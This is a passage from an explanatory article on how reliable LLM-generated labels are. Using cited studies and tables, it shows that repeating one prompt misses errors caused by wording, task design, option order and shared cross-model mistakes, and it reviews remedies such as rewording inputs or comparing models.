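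Even this design cannot supply enough items if the collection contains very few of them. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed flaws to measure how many their automated checker caught. At a prevalence of 10%, random selection would have meant reading around 1,000 records, so they chose more of the records that the checker had flagged. They still found it hard to reach 100, and their estimates had wide intervals. A user whose model splits its vote on only ten texts in the whole collection can label all ten and correct the mistakes, but ten texts give only a very rough estimate of how accurate the next split votes will be.

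## Errors that repeating the same prompt cannot reveal

More samples make a vote share more precise, and more gold labels make the estimate of a bin's accuracy more precise, but neither changes the prompt. When the shop sends a message five times, each call uses the same model, wording, definition of "complaint" and label order. Only the random draw of tokens differs. If the definition leads the model to read sarcasm as praise, it will probably do so in all five calls.

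An invented example shows how much repetition can miss. Suppose the shop could word its instructions in four equally sensible ways. The model labels a certain message "complaint" with a probability p of 0.98 under two of the wordings and 0.02 under the other two. Averaged over all four, the probability is 0.5, so the label depends almost entirely on which wording the shop happens to choose. Statisticians split the variance of such a label into two parts:

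average p × (1 − average p) = average of p(1 − p) within each wording + variance of p between wordings

0.25 = 0.02 + 0.23

Repeating one prompt measures only the variance among answers to that prompt, which is 0.02, or 8% of the total. The other 92% comes from the choice of wording, but the shop would see a nearly unanimous vote whichever of the four wordings it used.

Rewording the prompt would expose an error caused by its wording, but not an error that the model makes under every wording. A second model might expose the latter, unless it makes the same mistake. Varying the prompt or the model therefore helps more when errors change more often as a result.

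### Wording and task design

Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects on accuracy. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) had two models sort 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a number, a location or a person. Liu wrote 20 instructions with the same meaning and set the temperature to 0. Across the instructions, accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 39.2% to 75.6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

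GPT-4o mini must have given at least 131 of the 500 questions a correct label under the best prompt wording and a wrong one under the worst. Repeated calls at a temperature of 0 nearly always return the same label, so a researcher using either prompt would have seen vote shares close to 1.

Liu found much less variation when the models rated the truth of 1,200 political claims on a six-step scale, and suggests that tasks that depend on factual knowledge are more stable than tasks of interpretation, but two datasets are too few to establish that. The agreement measure for the political claims also gives partial credit for neighbouring ratings, which makes the labels look more stable. Answers to factual questions can still be unstable. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and found that paraphrasing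 a question often changed a previously correct answer.

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) kept the definitions and basic instructions fixed and varied the task design. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 designs, three times each at a temperature of 1. Depending on the design, the models labelled both categories in one call, in either order, or in separate calls. Each call contained one tweet or six, and the models gave their labels with or without a confidence rating.

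Median agreement (kappa) was 0.91 between runs of the same design and 0.76 between designs. Agreement with the majority of human coders was lower, at 0.54. Reiter and colleagues compared designs using the most common label from the three runs, which removes some of the run-to-run noise. Most of the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 therefore probably comes from differences between the designs.

The designs also affected how many tweets the models labelled as offensive or hateful. The table gives the standard deviation that each source adds to that percentage:

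| Source of variation | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of 3,000 tweets | 0.75 points | 0.86 points |
| Repeated runs | 0.36 points | 0.38 points |
| Task design | 5.60 points | 5.72 points |
| Choice of model | 3.25 points | 6.93 points |

Task design changed the result about 15 times as much as repetition did. The models labelled between 14.5% and 53.0% of the same tweets as hate speech, depending on the model and the design. A researcher who ran one model with one design three times would have seen almost none of this variation.

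A label that changes between designs is not necessarily wrong, since hate speech is a matter of judgement and none of the 12 designs is the correct one. Human labels also depend on the design. Across five versions of a labelling task for people, the standard deviation was 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech, compared with 4.6 and 5.1 across the six model designs that did not ask for confidence.

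Asking for a confidence rating raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share labelled hateful by 1.0 point. Adding a confidence request to a prompt may therefore change the model's labels. Accuracies measured with the old prompt may then no longer hold, although gold labels collected for it remain valid.

### The order of the options

A multiple-choice prompt also fixes the order of the options. Ding tested the effect of order on 48 GPQA questions whose correct answers were split evenly among the four letters. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 answered every question 50 times in the original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. Ding then compared the majority answers by content rather than by letter.

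After the options were shuffled, the content of the majority answer stayed the same on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. A model that always chose the same letter would keep the same content at most about 25% of the time. For both models, D was also the majority answer only about 15% of the time, before and after shuffling, compared with 25% if answers were spread evenly.

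This was hard to detect from vote shares. In Ding's fixed-prompt check, which also used 48 GPQA questions, the vote share was at least 0.8 on 63% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 81% for GPT-4.1. If the two sets of questions were the same, as seems likely, at least a quarter of them had both a high vote share and a majority answer that changed when the options were reordered. Fifty more samples with the options in their original order would have produced the same majority answers to those questions.

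Shuffling also lowered accuracy, from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so chance could account for some of the decline.

These questions are hard and the models often had to guess, so order may matter less when a model sorts plain customer messages. A shop that already pays for five calls per message can test this at little extra cost by listing the labels in a different order in some of the calls. The vote share will then reflect the effect of order as well as random sampling.

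### Why wrong samples agree

As described earlier, Lizhuo Zhang and colleagues found that much of the agreement among wrong samples in Ding's data can come from a stable preference for one wrong answer. They treated one participant's 50 samples of a question as a run, and looked only at runs in which the majority answer was wrong. Their agreement index is

index = average vote share in wrong runs ÷ d, where d = (1 − p) ÷ (C − 1)

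Here p is the accuracy of a single sample and C is the number of options, so d is the share each wrong option would get if errors were spread evenly. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, p is 0.474 and d is 0.175. The index is 4.94, so wrong majorities had an average vote share of 0.87.

They then built a reference for comparison:

1. Set aside one wrong run.
2. Use the other runs of the same question to estimate how often the model gives the correct answer and each wrong one.
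3. Simulate many runs of independent samples at those rates, and keep the ones with a wrong majority.
4. Calculate the index for the simulated runs and divide it by the index for the real ones.

The result, which they call coverage, is the fraction of the observed agreement that a fixed preference can reproduce. Suppose the other runs of a question gave the wrong option C 70% of the time. Simulated runs would then have an average vote share of about 0.70. If C received 90% of the votes in the run set aside, coverage would be 0.70 ÷ 0.90, or 0.78. Both indexes use the same d, so it cancels out of the ratio.

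Multiplying the published indexes by d turns them back into vote shares. These are the results for six of the nine model and prompt combinations on GPQA:

| Model | Vote share of wrong majorities | Simulated with a fixed preference | Simulated with errors spread evenly | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
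| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

(Coverage uses a slightly smaller set of runs than the vote shares for the GPT models, so it can differ a little from their ratio.)

The models favour a particular wrong option on each question, so a wrong majority can have a high vote share. If errors fell evenly on the wrong options, this would be rare, and a low score would usually reveal a wrong majority. For the GPT-4.1 family, coverage was lower on AIME (0.59 to 0.78) than on GPQA. For five open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families, coverage was between 1.00 and 1.06 on both benchmarks. Values slightly above 1 come from estimating each preference from only three other runs.

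The difference between the GPT and open-weight models may come entirely from how they were tested. The GPT-4.1 results come from Ding's course participants, who each wrote their own prompts, while every open-weight result comes from one fixed prompt and protocol, with four runs of 32 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7. Lizhuo Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of model family from that of protocol with their data. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3.5-122B was about as accurate on AIME as the GPT models but had a coverage of 1.04.

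The protocol seems the more likely explanation. Separate calls with an identical prompt are close to independent draws from one distribution, so a simulation of independent draws should reproduce them almost perfectly. Different prompts can change which answer the same model gives most often. If one participant's prompt usually leads to the answer 17 and another's to 23, the most common answer in their pooled runs has a smaller share than either participant saw, and coverage falls below 1.

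When Lizhuo Zhang and colleagues let the preference vary from run to run, the simulation produced 1.4 to 2.1 times the agreement observed on AIME. Variation between runs could therefore account for the unexplained part, but the simulation overshoots by too much to show that it does.

With a fixed prompt, then, agreement among wrong samples reflects little more than the model's preference under that prompt.

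### Changing the input between samples

One remedy is to use the same number of calls on different versions of the input. Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived Confidence Scoring for Data Annotation with Zero-Shot LLMs*, had a model rewrite each text in three ways: switching between active and passive voice, replacing words with synonyms, and turning a statement into a double negative. A label's score is its share of the votes across the original and the three rewrites. The method can also pool votes from several models, and it weights each model and type of rewrite.

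With three small open models combined, the method was more accurate than a majority vote on the original texts in all four datasets. Most of the gain came from gold labels, which Salimian and colleagues used to choose the weights and the cut-off for each label:

| Dataset | Majority vote, original text | With rewrites, equal weights | With rewrites, fitted weights and cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
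| Sentiment | 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Celebrity news, real or fake | 62% | 63% | 68% |
| News, biased or unbiased | 80% | 84% | 90% |
| Political news, real or fake | 90% | 88% | 92% |

Rewriting alone added one percentage point on average, and fitting added another four and a half. Salimian and colleagues did not measure calibration or discrimination, so their results do not show whether the score identifies wrong labels.

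Rewriting can also introduce errors. In one example, "strongly criticized" became "didn't weakly criticize", which means something slightly different. On the sentiment texts, the three-model vote was right 66% of the time for the originals and 45% for the double negatives. A model that changes its label after such a rewrite may have understood both versions correctly.

Leaving the question intact and adding a neutral sentence before it avoids this problem. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a remark about artists releasing EPs in front of a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They drew 30 answers to the original question and 30 with added sentences, and scored how similar the two sets of answers were. These are average AUROC values for 16 models:

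| Benchmark | Same prompt repeated | Paraphrased prompt | Neutral sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, multiple choice | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| School statistics, multiple choice | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| SVAMP, arithmetic | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| SimpleQA, short factual answers | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| HumanEval, programming | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| FActScore, long factual answers | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |

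On all six benchmarks, adding a sentence gave the best ranking and paraphrasing did slightly worse than plain repetition. Wu and colleagues suggest that paraphrases sometimes change the meaning, which fits the trouble with double negatives. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, which are closest to classification, the gain from the added sentence was eight points on one and only two on the other, where the score remained weak. Wu and colleagues also found a cluster of statistics questions that the models kept getting wrong with or without the added sentence.

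Adding context can also be too strict a test, because misleading context can easily overturn a unanimous answer that is correct. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 factual questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. A user who distrusted any answer that changed would have rejected about two thirds of these correct answers.

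Xu and colleagues propose checking whether the model also knows related facts. Their neighbourhood score is

score = share correct on the question × (product of the shares correct on m related questions)^(1/m)

If a model is always right on the main question and right 100%, 90% and 40% of the time on three related ones, the score is 1 × (1 × 0.9 × 0.4)^(1/3), or 0.71. Misleading context lowered Qwen3's accuracy on questions it had always answered correctly. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the roughly one-third of these questions with the highest scores, and by 28.8 points on those with the lowest scores.

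The score requires the correct answer to every question, so, like sample accuracy, it cannot serve as a confidence score for unlabelled items. Xu and colleagues also tested it only on questions the model had answered correctly. Their results therefore concern how stable correct answers are, and do not show whether related questions could expose a wrong one.

### Errors that survive rewording

The finance study by Xiang Zhang and colleagues directly tested how many errors persist when the question is altered. Of the errors by GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 across the altered versions.

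Each score covers four answers, one to the original question and three to altered versions of it. For multiple-choice questions, it is an entropy score like the one in the radiology study, but with log 4 as the divisor. A 3–1 split scores 0.59, so a multiple-choice answer passes the 0.8 cut-off only if all four answers agree. Raising the cut-off from 0.6 to 1.0 therefore changes nothing for these questions. Xiang Zhang and colleagues present the stable error rate over this range as evidence that the problem does not depend on the cut-off, but most of that stability follows from the formula.

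The finding that 77.7% of the consistent errors had identical answers in every version probably just reflects the share of those errors that came from multiple-choice questions. The 77.7% is 942 errors, exactly the number of consistent errors in the three multiple-choice sets, where a high score requires identical answers. The remaining 271 match the number from FinQA, a set of calculation questions with free-form answers.

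| Questions | Errors | Errors with consistency of 0.8 or above | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1, investment analysis | 515 | 248 | 48% |
| CFA Level 2, investment analysis | 542 | 317 | 58% |
| CMT, market analysis | 630 | 377 | 60% |
| FinQA, free-form calculations | 327 | 271 | 83% |

For multiple-choice questions alone, 942 of 1,687 errors (56%) were consistent. Changing the input exposed the other 44%, so a reviewer who relied on such changes would miss more than half of the errors.

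Some changes might be expected to expose more errors than others. The table gives consistent errors as a percentage of all observations for five of the ten kinds of change, so a lower figure is better:

| Change to the input | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, varied reasoning instructions | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Options reordered | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Question reworded | 6.4% | 5.3% |
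| Question translated | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Irrelevant text added | 7.8% | 9.7% |

Varying only the reasoning instructions, the change closest to plain repetition, left about as many consistent errors as reordering or rewording did. Translation left slightly fewer. The comparison is rough because the study does not give the total number of errors for each kind of change, and the high figures for irrelevant text seem to come entirely from the calculation questions. Still, there is no sign that any one kind of change would have exposed most of the errors.

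### Asking a second model

A second model may have different preferences, so its agreement ought to be better evidence than another sample from the first. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. For the questions that both models got wrong, Ding counted how often they chose the same wrong option. The expected rate comes from shuffling the wrong answers between questions, which allows for any general preference for certain letters:

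| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Observed rate | Expected rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% | 0.07 |

Models from the two companies shared wrong answers about twice as often as expected, although the result for Opus could be chance. The shared errors also had high vote shares, averaging about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for the Claude models. Similar training data or mistakes in the answer key could cause this. All four models got six of the questions wrong, including one where the key gives B and every model chose D.

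GPT-4.1 gave the same answer as each Claude model on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions (48% to 63%). Ten of the answers it shared with Haiku were wrong, as were ten of those it shared with Sonnet, which is 34% to 45% of the shared answers in each pair. For Opus, the figure was 21% to 27%. GPT-4.1 alone was wrong about half the time on such questions. An answer was therefore more likely to be correct when models from different companies agreed on it, but the error rate was still much too high to accept the answer on that basis. Errors may overlap less when answers are open-ended, as Tan and colleagues found for two open models.

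The finance study also found that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both wrong on 282 of 4,264 observations, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. Some of that excess arises because a hard question is hard for both models and appears several times in altered forms.

Xiang Zhang and colleagues conclude that using several models does not detect these errors, but their counts suggest that comparing two models would catch more than a third of either model's errors. If the models had similar error rates, the expected overlap of 45 implies that each was wrong on about 440 observations. The other model was right on about 160 of those, so the two answers would differ. A reviewer could catch these errors by reading the roughly 310 observations on which only one model was wrong, about 7% of the total. Where both models were wrong, comparing them would reveal a problem only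 if their wrong answers differed.
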